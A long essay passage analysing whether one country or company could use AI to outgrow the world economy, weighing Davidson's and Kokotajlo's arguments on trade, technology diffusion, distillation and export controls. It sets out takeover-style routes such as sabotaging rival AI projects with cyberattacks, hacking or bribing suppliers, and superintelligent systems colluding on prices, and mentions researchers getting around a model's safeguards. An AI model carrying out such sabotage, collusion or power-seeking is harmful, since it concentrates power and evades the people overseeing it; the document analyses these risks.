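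Hanson's argument starts from specialisation. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. Now a factory assembles parts from other countries, made with materials from still others. Transport is expensive, but specialists who work near each other get so much better at their work that the gains exceed the expense. Research depends on the rest of the world too. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, and chipmakers can keep doing it because a richer world spends more on the problem. He notes that when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

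A small country or a company could take over the world only with a technology that met two conditions. Progress in the technology would have to depend only on its own earlier progress, so that a small group could keep advancing without outside help. That progress alone would also have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that no technology had yet met both conditions.

AI now comes closer to meeting the first condition than anything did then, because AI systems write most of the code at the companies that develop them. The second condition is harder to meet. Hanson illustrated it with nanotechnology, which was expected to make the machines used in manufacturing very cheap. Those machines cost about 5 percent of GDP, and manufacturing as a whole costs about 15 percent. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also require AI that could run a whole factory, including quality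 control and repairs.

He predicted that software would get smarter collectively, as many specialised programs, long before anyone built a single program with broad common sense. That now looks wrong, because large language models put a lot of the world's expertise into one system that its owner can copy. A country with such a system needs foreign experts less, which removes one reason to trade, but it still needs foreign minerals and machines. AI also makes well-connected economies more capable, so an isolated economy doesn't gain on them just by having AI.

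### Why half of world output matters

Hanson compared a small group with everyone else. A country with a large share of the world economy would lose less by giving up trade, and in the Forethought essay Davidson tries to estimate how large that share would have to be.

If countries trade freely, they grow as a single bloc, and under Davidson's hyperbolic equation the bigger bloc pulls ahead. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output. It could then stop trading with the others and still outgrow them.

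Davidson doubts that the United States could raise its share of the world economy from 25 percent to 50 by striking good deals with each country separately. It would be in a poor position to bargain, because its share would shrink towards zero if the talks failed. There is also an obvious fair deal, in which all countries gain by the same proportion, so their shares stay the same. A century of trade has also not given the United States a majority of the world economy so far.

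The 50 percent threshold applies only if the other countries keep trading with each other. If they split into closed regions, the leader would only have to be bigger than the largest region, and at market prices the US economy is already bigger than China's or the EU's. A leader with less than half of the world economy would therefore have a reason to keep its rivals from trading with each other.

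A bare majority isn't worth much, though. Suppose two blocs stop trading and then follow the same pattern of growth. The table shows the factor by which the larger bloc's output must grow before it makes up 90 percent of their combined output. The middle column uses Davidson's equation, and the last column uses Davidson and Hadshar's weaker estimate, in which the growth rate doubles only after three doublings of output.

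| Larger bloc's share at the break | Growth needed to reach 90%, Davidson's equation | The same, weaker acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 400-fold | 4 million-fold |
| 55% | 36-fold | 3,800-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold | 420-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 15-fold |

The first row uses Davidson's count for the American-led bloc. Growth of 4 million-fold far exceeds Davidson and Hadshar's energy limit for Earth, so the bloc would have to expand into space or learn to produce far more with each unit of energy. The bloc would do better if its lead in AI made it grow faster than an outsider of the same size, but then its size wouldn't be the reason it pulled ahead.

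Such a thin majority would also give every member a veto. If Australia left and took its 1.5 percent with it, the bloc would fall below half. Including South Korea and Taiwan, which Davidson leaves out, would add about two percentage points.

### What happens if talks fail

A country with a clear majority of world output could demand much more from its trading partners, because each side's bargaining power depends on what it would have without a deal. Davidson imagines a complete break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent of the smaller total, and could still outgrow the others. It could therefore insist on terms that let it keep outgrowing them, and the others might accept, since they too would lose two thirds of their output in a break.

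A leader could lose its majority of world output if a break in trade hurt it more than everyone else. If its output fell by two-thirds while everyone else's fell by half, a leader that started with 60 percent would be left with exactly half. A leader that started with 55 percent would lose its majority if its output fell by 60 percent while everyone else's fell by half. The country that can't get a vital machine would be hit harder.

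Davidson expects the loss of output to be brief, because by then the economy would be growing so fast. After falling to a third of its size, an economy that doubles every year would recover in 1.6 years, and one that doubles every week would recover in 11 days. But if larger economies grow faster, an economy that has just shrunk grows more slowly. By Davidson's equation, if an economy was growing at a rate that would double it in a year before the fall, it would need nearly three years to recover.

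Even if it lacks no parts, a leader that stops trading loses the growth that came from belonging to a larger economy. Suppose the world trades as one economy and grows at 4 percent a year. By the same equation, a leader that leaves with 55 percent of output starts out growing at 2.2 percent. Output would reach infinity in 25 years with trade and in 45 years for the leader alone. If the world were already growing at 69 percent a year, those times would be 1.4 and 2.6 years. A leader that wants to break away would therefore do better to wait until growth is very fast, but by then more of the new factories and robots may be in other countries.

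The Forethought essay compares three paths. If trade continues freely, the United States doesn't outgrow the world. If trade breaks off suddenly, everyone's output drops, and the United States then recovers and pulls ahead. If the United States decouples gradually, its output never falls, but for a while it grows more slowly than it would have with trade. Davidson thinks the gradual path is especially plausible.

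A mild split has begun between the two largest economies, the United States and China. The consultancy BCG (2026) reports that each is building its own set of AI technologies to reduce its dependence on the other, and that the two sets are increasingly incompatible. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that such splits can widen the gaps between countries, because investment in AI needs specialised equipment and supply chains that only a few countries have. Its model also includes "connector economies", which pass capital between blocs that no longer deal with each other directly. Having more of these economies makes it harder for a leader to cut off other countries.

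Companies have little reason to help their country decouple. An American firm that sells to a German one keeps the profit from the sale, while any loss in America's future share of world output falls on the country as a whole. Davidson concludes that the government would have to forbid such sales or make foreign buyers pay extra for what their country gains. He says setting that charge correctly would take very impressive coordination. Shutting out other democracies in order to dominate them would also make Americans poorer and offend many of them.

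### Chipmaking as a test

Advanced chips are the hardest product for a country to make without trade. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's most advanced chips. Davidson asks readers to imagine that the United States had to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more chips.

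A break in trade would stop the leader from getting more chips, though the ones it already had would keep working. If its computing power had been doubling every seven months, as the world's has, six months without new chips would leave it with 45 percent less computing power than if trade had continued.

Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about ASML in their exchange on the essay. Davidson imagined an American AI company that reaches AGI first and offers to help ASML design better machines. He thought it was unclear who would get the profits, because ASML has a strong monopoly and could wait six months for a rival's AI to catch up, then deal with the rival instead. If the leader tried to do without ASML, the rival could work with ASML and narrow the lead.

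Kokotajlo replied that a leader with superintelligence would find ways around an uncooperative supplier. It could hack ASML and steal the designs, buy the company, or bribe its engineers to defect. It could also pay ASML's suppliers enormous sums and build the machines itself in less than six months. He added that ASML is close to the best case for Davidson's argument, because robots, raw materials and most manufactured goods have many sellers, who would struggle to hold out together.

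Davidson doubted that hacking would work, since these companies already expect it and keep their secrets on isolated computers and in people's heads. Going directly to ASML's suppliers would take many months, because ASML built up its factories from many years of their output. He also thought that many other firms in the chip supply chain have monopolies about as strong as TSMC's, though weaker than ASML's. But he conceded that if the leader could keep everyone else from developing superintelligence for years, perhaps by sabotage, ASML could not wait for a rival to the leader. He called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

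Several of Kokotajlo's methods are crimes, and a leader that used them would no longer be outgrowing the world peacefully. Buying ASML and outbidding it for parts are ordinary business, but the Dutch government could block a takeover, and the parts take time to make. So Davidson seems right that ASML could hold out for a large share of the gains if the leader were only six months ahead, though it probably couldn't if the lead were several years.

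The answer also depends on who leads. An American-led bloc that included the main chipmaking countries would already have most of the supply chain, though its members would expect to share the profits. China would have to build its own supply chain, and BCG finds that China has continued to close the gap in computing power.

RAND's model can't show whether dependence on trade would stop one country from pulling away, because it represents all hardware with a single number and leaves out the supply chain behind it. In an appendix, Sytsma writes that trade could also entrench a lead. If the leader sells its AI-intensive products to the follower, both may benefit, but the follower has less reason to develop its own.

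### Would the leader have to sell more cheaply?

A country that grows faster than everyone else has more to sell and may have to cut its prices to find buyers, which would share some of its gains with them. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) builds a model of the world economy on this effect.

Their model resembles a world of automated economies in that output is proportional to capital, as it is when machines do all the work. Technology doesn't spread between countries in the model, and without trade, a country that invested more would grow faster than the others forever.

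With trade, each country makes its own set of products and buys everyone else's. A country that builds up capital faster than average floods the world with its products, and their price falls. Investing there then pays less, so its growth slows. Meanwhile its purchases push up the price of what other countries make, and investment there pays more. The price of a country's exports relative to its imports, called its terms of trade, is

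terms of trade = (n / y)^(1 / (ε − 1))

where n is the country's range of products, y is its income relative to the rest of the world, and ε measures how readily buyers switch between products. Acemoglu and Ventura estimate ε at 2.6. If a country's relative income rises tenfold and its range of products stays the same, its exports lose about three quarters of their value in terms of imports.

In the long run, every country in this model grows at the same rate, however small the volume of trade. But equal growth rates don't mean equal incomes. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world income and then finds a way to get a higher return on its investments than anyone else would at the same export prices. It grows faster until falling prices cancel the advantage. With trade at 30 percent of income, as in most rich countries, its share of world income settles at these levels:

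| Leader's advantage in return on investment | Share of world income, starting from 25% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 93% |

If trade were only 10 percent of income, a 20 percent advantage in returns on investment would give the leader 86 percent of world income. So even if the price effect works as the model assumes, a leader whose investments earned twice the return would end up with nearly all of it. Trade keeps the gap from widening forever, but the gap can become enormous before it stops growing.

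The evidence for this effect is modest. Across 79 countries between 1965 and 1985, Acemoglu and Ventura found no overall relation between growth and changes in the terms of trade. They suspected that better technology was obscuring the relation, because a country that improves its products can grow faster without cutting prices. To isolate growth that came from adding capital, they used the tendency of countries to grow faster when they start out poor for their level of schooling and health. Each extra percentage point of this annual growth went with a fall of 0.6 points a year in the terms of trade. The estimate was about the same but less certain without the oil exporters, and they describe these results as preliminary.

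A leader in AI would probably grow through both better technology and more capital, and growth of that kind had no visible effect on prices in these data.

In the model, the effect would not hold for an economy that could make everything itself, because the effect disappears as trade approaches zero. It also disappears if foreign buyers can't tell one country's goods from another's, or if a country's range of products grows in step with its income, since the country then sells more kinds of things instead of more of the same things.

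Acemoglu and Ventura give a reason to think the range of products would not grow that fast. In the version of their model where countries choose what to make, every product needs a worker to run its production, and a country has only so many workers. AI that could do all human work would remove this limit. The leader could then keep adding new products as it grew, so its prices wouldn't have to fall.

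Lower export prices would hardly affect a very large leader. If it made 90 percent of world output, other countries could buy at most about a ninth of what it produced. Its demand for their goods, which would become scarce and valuable, would still help them. But a leader that could make its own substitutes wouldn't need those goods, and one trying to outgrow the world could decide not to buy them.

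### Who owns the growth?

If one country's AI runs factories in other countries, goods can be produced in one place while the profits go to another. Davidson expects this by default, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Robots built in Germany under the direction of American AI would build the next generation of robots there too, so production would stay spread around the world.

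How much of this counts as American output depends on the contract. If a German company rents American AI, the fee is an American export and counts toward American GDP. If an American company owns a factory in Germany, the output counts toward German GDP, but the profits belong to Americans. Those profits are part of American gross national income, which measures what a country's residents earn at home and abroad. A leader could therefore earn most of the world's income without producing most of its output.

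Suppose AI raises output tenfold in every country, and the United States starts with a quarter of world output. American AI suppliers would have to collect 37 percent of other countries' gains as fees to raise that share to half, and 96 percent to raise it to 90 percent.

Innovators have historically kept far less than that. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American businesses kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. At first they captured around 7 percent, but competition reduced those profits by about a fifth each year. Most of the value went to customers through lower prices. If American AI suppliers kept 2.2 percent of the foreign gain, the American share of world output in this example would rise only from 25 to 26.5 percent.

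Nordhaus measured firms that faced competitors and imitators, but a company with the only superintelligence would face neither. Davidson thinks a single American supplier might charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains from working with German industry. If several suppliers competed, most of the gains might go to the German companies that provided the factories. Kokotajlo doubts that competition would shift the gains this way, because he expects only a few suppliers, whose superintelligent systems would be smart enough to coordinate on prices unless very strong regulation stopped them.

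Kokotajlo compares the situation with European expansion after 1500, an analogy Davidson called chilling. Most of the world's labour and raw materials were outside Europe then too, and rival European companies and nations competed for them, yet Africans, Americans and Asians didn't end up with most of the gains. Europeans built factories, mines, plantations and railways on other people's land, and Kokotajlo says much of this was peaceful trade.

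It is a good warning against assuming that the owners of land and labour will be paid well for them. It is weaker evidence about trade, because Europeans also used conquest, slavery and legal monopolies, and we can't tell from the result how much they would have gained from trade alone.

Host governments could tax part of the profits. Kokotajlo agrees that they would get a substantial amount if the country with superintelligence allowed it, but he doubts that the money would buy much, since that country would keep its best technology for itself. There is also a limit to how much they could tax. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) points out that production which hardly needs human workers can move between countries much more easily, so a government that taxes AI heavily may drive it elsewhere. Governments might respond by requiring that more of their strategic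 goods come from domestic producers. A mine can't move, and ASML's network of suppliers can't move quickly, but a robot factory that needs only electricity and materials could go wherever taxes are lowest. If it went to the United States, its output would move there along with the profits.

The owners of the AI could also threaten to withhold it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme scenario in which AI companies based mainly in the United States and China absorb much of the world economy, including energy and logistics. These companies could sell their services anywhere without a local presence, and could cut off a whole country, the equivalent of a national strike. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, and says that the concentration of the economy depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading models. If Germany could switch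 to another supplier's AI within a few weeks, it could tax the first supplier and risk being cut off. Otherwise, a cutoff would stop its factories, even though they were on German soil and might be German-owned.

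## Would technology spread fast enough to keep rivals level?

Even if no foreign supplier could hold a leader back, other countries might copy its technology and keep it from outgrowing the rest of the world. Davidson considers this the strongest objection in the Forethought essay, and it is the part he is least sure about.

Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, because an inventor has to try many things that don't work, while a copier already knows that something works and often has an example to study. In 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a graph showing how its results improved as it used more computing power on a problem. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. DeepSeek then built R1 by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson also considers it unrealistic to stop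 another country from getting a few chips or robots and taking them apart.

The leader's own companies would spread much of the technology by selling it abroad. A German manufacturer that buys an American robot pays nothing extra for what its engineers learn from it. A company that refused out of patriotism to sell abroad would mostly lose the business to a competitor.

Only a government or a bloc of allies could block such sales, and it would also have to keep out spies and hackers. If only one country banned them, buyers might switch to Chinese AI companies. A small group that had seized power might find a ban easier to enforce, because obedient AI could run the government and much of the economy for them.

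Davidson suggests that American companies might get around this problem by instructing their AI systems not to help foreign customers copy anything. The leader could then sell AI labour abroad and keep more of the know-how. But the customers would still have the machines that the AI had helped them build.

### Hoarded ideas and shared ideas

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leading AI project could keep its ideas to itself. In his toy model, several projects search for ideas, and each project either publishes an idea for everyone to use or hoards it for its own use. The project with the most hoarded ideas can therefore use more ideas than any other project, even if the rest of the world combined is finding more.

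Kokotajlo gave two reasons to expect that a leading AI project could hoard its inventions. First, leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become 10 or 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. Second, the project wouldn't need to sell its inventions to survive. DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even if progress was gradual.

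Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone finds ideas ten times faster, a leader must hoard ten times as many ideas to stay three years ahead. He compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

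That comparison assumes both projects share nothing. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, both projects advance faster and the lead in time shrinks.

The toy model also tells us by roughly how much. Suppose a project's speed is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, and a share p of the leader's new ideas are ones it found and hoarded itself. Suppose the follower also hoards what it finds. By the time research is ten times faster, the lead in ideas has grown by a factor of 10^p, so the lead in time has changed by a factor of

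10^p / 10 = 10^(p − 1)

For a project that starts three years ahead, this gives:

| Share of the leader's new ideas that it hoards | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 times as large | 3 years |
| 50% | 3.2 times as large | 11 months |
| 30% | 2 times as large | 7 months |
| 10% | 1.3 times as large | 4.5 months |

In the last row, the leader is 4.5 months ahead in a world moving ten times faster, which is equivalent to a lead of 3.8 years at the old pace. The original argument needed the lead to become equivalent to 30 years.

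Kokotajlo concluded that the corrected argument supports nearly the opposite view when many projects share in the progress. He still thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably have enough of a lead. He also noted that Christiano, who doubted a small team could pull ahead, thought a major world power might.

The correction is less damaging for a country than for a company, because ideas that American firms share with each other but not with foreigners still count as hoarded. A country that found half of all new ideas and shared none abroad would be in the second row of the table, though no country is that secretive today.

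### Do people copy too slowly?

In a 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo asked what would happen if one country's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal. Foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to buy a new product, take it apart, work out how it was made and set up a factory to make it. By then the product would be obsolete. Secrets would also stop leaking, because AI systems would hold the important ones and human spies couldn't get jobs at companies staffed entirely by AI.

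Davidson saw no reason why inventing would speed up more than copying, since a copier does the same kind of work with extra clues. In a faster economy, goods would also reach other countries sooner and customers would adopt them sooner. He agreed that spying would decline, but thought that selling products and publishing results probably spread more technology than spying did.

Kokotajlo had pictured superintelligent AI in one country and unaided people in the others, while Davidson had pictured very capable AI on both sides. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might become almost 100 times faster if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce, but he didn't expect them to have one for the first few months, or possibly years.

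Suppose unaided engineers need a year to copy a product. In that year, a leader moving 100 times faster than normal would make a century's worth of progress. If AI made the copiers ten times faster, they would need five weeks, and the leader would make ten years' worth of progress in that time. If their AI was as good as the leader's, they would need less than four days, and the leader would make one year's worth, the same as if nobody had sped up.

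Followers might be able to rent the AI they needed. Davidson expected both American and Chinese AI to be on sale in Europe. Kokotajlo replied that Chinese AI six months behind would be of little use during an intelligence explosion. In the *AI 2027* scenario, when the leader's algorithms are improving 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that in such a scenario a six-month lead could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster, and that Germany might then be unable to catch up using Chinese AI.

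American AI would be good enough to copy American products, but whether German firms could use it for that depends on who sells it. If several American companies compete, German firms can probably buy what they need. A company that makes the products as well as the AI would refuse to help anyone copy them. One that sells only AI would profit from helping German firms copy them, unless the American government stopped it.

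The two also disagreed about how long the gap would matter. Davidson pointed out that AI software would eventually stop improving so quickly, and Germany would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If building up robots and factories took many more years, Germany might still catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial explosion to overlap with the intelligence explosion, and to be so fast that the leader would have more than half of the world's useful production before a six-month gap closed.

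The answer depends on whether rivals have comparable AI while the leader is turning its software into factories. The industrial estimates favour Davidson, because if robots take about a year to double for the first time, rivals six months behind would have comparable AI before that doubling was complete. Kokotajlo's case needs either much faster construction or a leader that can keep rivals from getting comparable AI for years. Davidson said it was hard to know whether physical capital could double in under three months so soon after an intelligence explosion.

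### How slowly technology used to spread

Past technologies took decades to spread. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, puts the average lag at 42 years.

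A lag like that would give a leader far more time than it needed, but newer technologies have spread faster. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converged at 4 percent a year, a pace that halves a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

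The averages also include many poor countries. A leader in AI has to outgrow its strongest rivals too, and they adopt new technology much sooner than the average country.

### How far behind are the followers in AI?

In AI, the lag is a matter of months. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 model about 8 months behind the leading American systems in spring 2026. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

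Countries without a leading AI company can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the gap with American models seemed to shrink again. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected China to match Anthropic's Fable until early 2027. Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but behind the newer Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

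The gap depends a lot on the task. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 took first place in a test of web page design, where people choose the result they prefer, but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Some American models solved close to 90 percent. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 also did significantly worse than the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. Mathematics is probably more relevant than web design to an intelligence explosion, so the lower estimates of the lag may be too low.

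A seven-month lag also leaves a larger gap in capability than it once did. Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before, so seven months of progress now equals about 13 months at the old pace.

According to Kokotajlo's corrected model, faster progress should shorten the lag in months if most ideas are public. The evidence is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. But Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Both changes are small, and neither is much evidence of what would happen if progress were 10 or 100 times faster.

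All of these figures come from a world where American companies sell their models and Chinese companies learn from them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and training on American models' answers. They want to know how close China would get if American companies slowed down. To judge whether the United States could outgrow the world, we would instead need to know how far behind China would fall if American companies stopped sharing their models, which is probably more than seven months.

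### Learning from the leader's answers

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

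Distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it. It also illustrates Davidson's objection, because the American company earns a fee for each answer but nothing for what the Chinese model learns from it.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that when US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, analysts said distillation was not the only explanation for China's progress.

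Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The Decoder suggests distillation may also explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other things. A follower that depends on distillation can stay close behind the leader, but would have trouble if the leader stopped selling its models' answers.

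American companies have started making distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. If the safeguards keep working, American companies could sell AI abroad while rivals learn less from each sale, which would weaken Davidson's objection.

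### Chips and export controls

A Chinese company that learns a better training method can use it straight away, but it can't copy a data centre. If two countries had identical software and one had ten times as many chips, that country could run ten times as many AI researchers. American companies still spend far more on data centres than Chinese companies do, although BCG finds that China has been closing the gap in computing power.

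Chinese developers have needed surprisingly little computing power to stay close to their American rivals. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. But it came out more than five months later, so Moonshot had more published work to learn from, and Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative.

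The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in data centres abroad. A licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to cut off large-scale access of this kind. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing power. A one-year interval would add about three months to its average lag behind the frontier, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. The rule could also delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

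Shortages also encourage developers to make better use of what they have. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If chip controls lead to more efficiency gains like this, they will slow China down less than we would expect from its loss of computing power.

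Export controls seem to lengthen rivals' lag by months, not years. That could matter enormously in an intelligence explosion but would matter little in an economy that took a year or more to double. If output doubled every year, even a 13-month lead would raise a country's share of world output from a quarter to only about 41 percent.

### Models that stay in the laboratory

Most measurements of the lag compare models that outsiders can test, but a company can use a model for months before releasing it. In the forum exchange *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Another replied that the true gap was about six months, because Anthropic was already using its much stronger Mythos internally in February.

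The second way of counting suits this argument better because a leader can use an unreleased model to do research and design factories, and nobody abroad can distill it or study how it behaves. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may be widening because American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they can do less with them because they have fewer chips.

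Governments have also begun to intervene. The US government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and it told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first, according to Fortune. Its concern was hacking, but the controls show that a government can stop its companies from selling their best models abroad, at least for a while. A longer ban would cost those companies a lot of revenue and give Chinese competitors an opportunity.

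### Having AI and using it widely

A country can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, but to run an economy with it, the country also needs chips, electricity, robots, and firms that know how to reorganise their work. Economists therefore measure when a technology arrives separately from how intensively people use it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri finding that new technologies now reach other countries sooner, but may take longer than before to spread widely within them.

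*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* models a country that imports AI. The model multiplies the speed at which the country catches up by its capacity to absorb technology, which depends on things like openness to trade, foreign investment and workers' skills. If that capacity is close to zero, the country hardly benefits, however good the available AI is.

Most countries could therefore have nearly the best AI and still fall far behind, but China is less likely to. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models reinforce its dominance in industry. According to Reuters, Beijing encourages distillation because it makes AI cheaper to use in factories. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the United States leads in AI investment and China leads in robots. China could be seven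 months behind in models and still be the first to use them across its manufacturing.

A single rival that keeps up is enough to limit a leader's share of world output. Suppose the United States and China grow equally fast and leave everyone else so far behind that the others' output is negligible. The United States would end up with about 60 percent of world output if we start from today's shares at market prices, and 43 percent if we start from shares at purchasing power parity. To gain a much larger share, it would have to outgrow China too, the country best placed to copy it.

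## Could a single company outgrow the world?

To outgrow the world, a company would have to outgrow its competitors at home as well as China. Davidson thinks this is unlikely but possible. In an appendix to the Forethought essay, he describes two steps by which one company could come to produce more than half of the world's output, in factories it owned in any number of countries. His argument depends on no government stopping the company.

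### The two steps

First, the company gains a monopoly on frontier AI by automating its research before anyone else and buying most of the world's AI chips. Better algorithms help it outbid rivals for chips, because it gets more work out of each one. Davidson adds that the company might lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. It would then have to keep the monopoly for months or years, partly by fighting antitrust cases and making the government depend on its services. By that time AI would do far more thinking than people, so a company with nearly all the frontier AI would control nearly all of the world's effective cognitive work.

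The second step is to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, or four times a yearly output of $100 trillion. A company spending $1 trillion a year would take 400 years to spend that much. So it has to build machines that build more machines, and its capital must pass $400 trillion before another company automates AI research and acquires a similar number of chips.

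### How many doublings fit into the lead?

Davidson first supposes that the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before its rivals catch up. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

Davidson calls these assumptions generous. They leave no margin at today's prices, because four times the IMF's forecast for world output in 2026 is also $512 trillion. If capital doubled once a year, as the industrial estimates suggest for the first robots, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

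In a later exchange with readers, Davidson described the version he considered most plausible. The company spends $250 billion on physical capital, has a six-month lead, and starts with robots that double every month. Six monthly doublings would turn $250 billion into $16 trillion, which is 4 percent of the $400 trillion it needs. To reach $400 trillion within six months, its capital would have to grow 1,600-fold, which takes 10.6 doublings, or an average of one every 17 days.

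Davidson therefore also assumed that the doublings would speed up. The next table shows how much this matters when growth starts from $250 billion and lasts six months.

| First doubling takes | Doubling time halves after every | Capital after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Never | $0.35 trillion |
| 3 months | Never | $1 trillion |
| 1 month | Never | $16 trillion |
| 1 month | 5 doublings | $32 trillion |
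| 1 month | 3 doublings | Over $400 trillion |
| 2 months | 3 doublings | $2 trillion |

Three doublings is Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for the economy as a whole. At that pace, a company that starts with monthly doublings passes $400 trillion after five and a half months. If its first doubling takes two months, it gets nowhere near. (The table speeds growth up in steps. With smooth acceleration, the last row would be about $9 trillion, still only 2 percent of the target.)

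Even the successful case requires extraordinarily fast growth, with the last doublings each taking less than four days. Davidson and Hadshar thought such speeds might be possible eventually, but this company's robots would have to reach them within half a year.

With the same acceleration, the company needs a monopoly about five and a half times as long as its first doubling, however long that doubling takes. If its robots took a year to double at first, it would have to keep others from developing comparable AI for about five and a half years. Davidson says outgrowing the world would be much easier for a company that could keep its monopoly indefinitely by continually buying up new chips or sabotaging other projects.

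### Why Davidson changed the starting point

Davidson's original calculation began when the company developed AGI, and he thought monthly doublings were unlikely that early. A reader asked why he didn't use the doubling time from later in the intelligence explosion, when growth should be much faster.

His reason was learning by doing in manufacturing. Suppose the company has built up $200 trillion of capital when the rest of the world, with $400 trillion, develops AGI. In its next doubling, the rest of the world builds another $400 trillion, twice as much as the company has built in its history. If robots improve with manufacturing experience, the rest of the world then has better robots as well as more of them, and the company can't catch up.

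Davidson realised that this reasoning leaves out the company's better AI, which might learn much more from each robot it builds. He moved the starting point to the end of the software intelligence explosion, when AI software stops improving so quickly. Rivals' AI then roughly catches up with the company's, so the company does have to own more physical capital by that time. But it also has longer to experiment with robots, and much better AI to design them, before it needs the monthly doublings. The company might also gain from building its robots in many generations, because each can improve on the last, while the rest of the world would build as many in one generation.

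Davidson suggested a formula for how fast robot technology improves:

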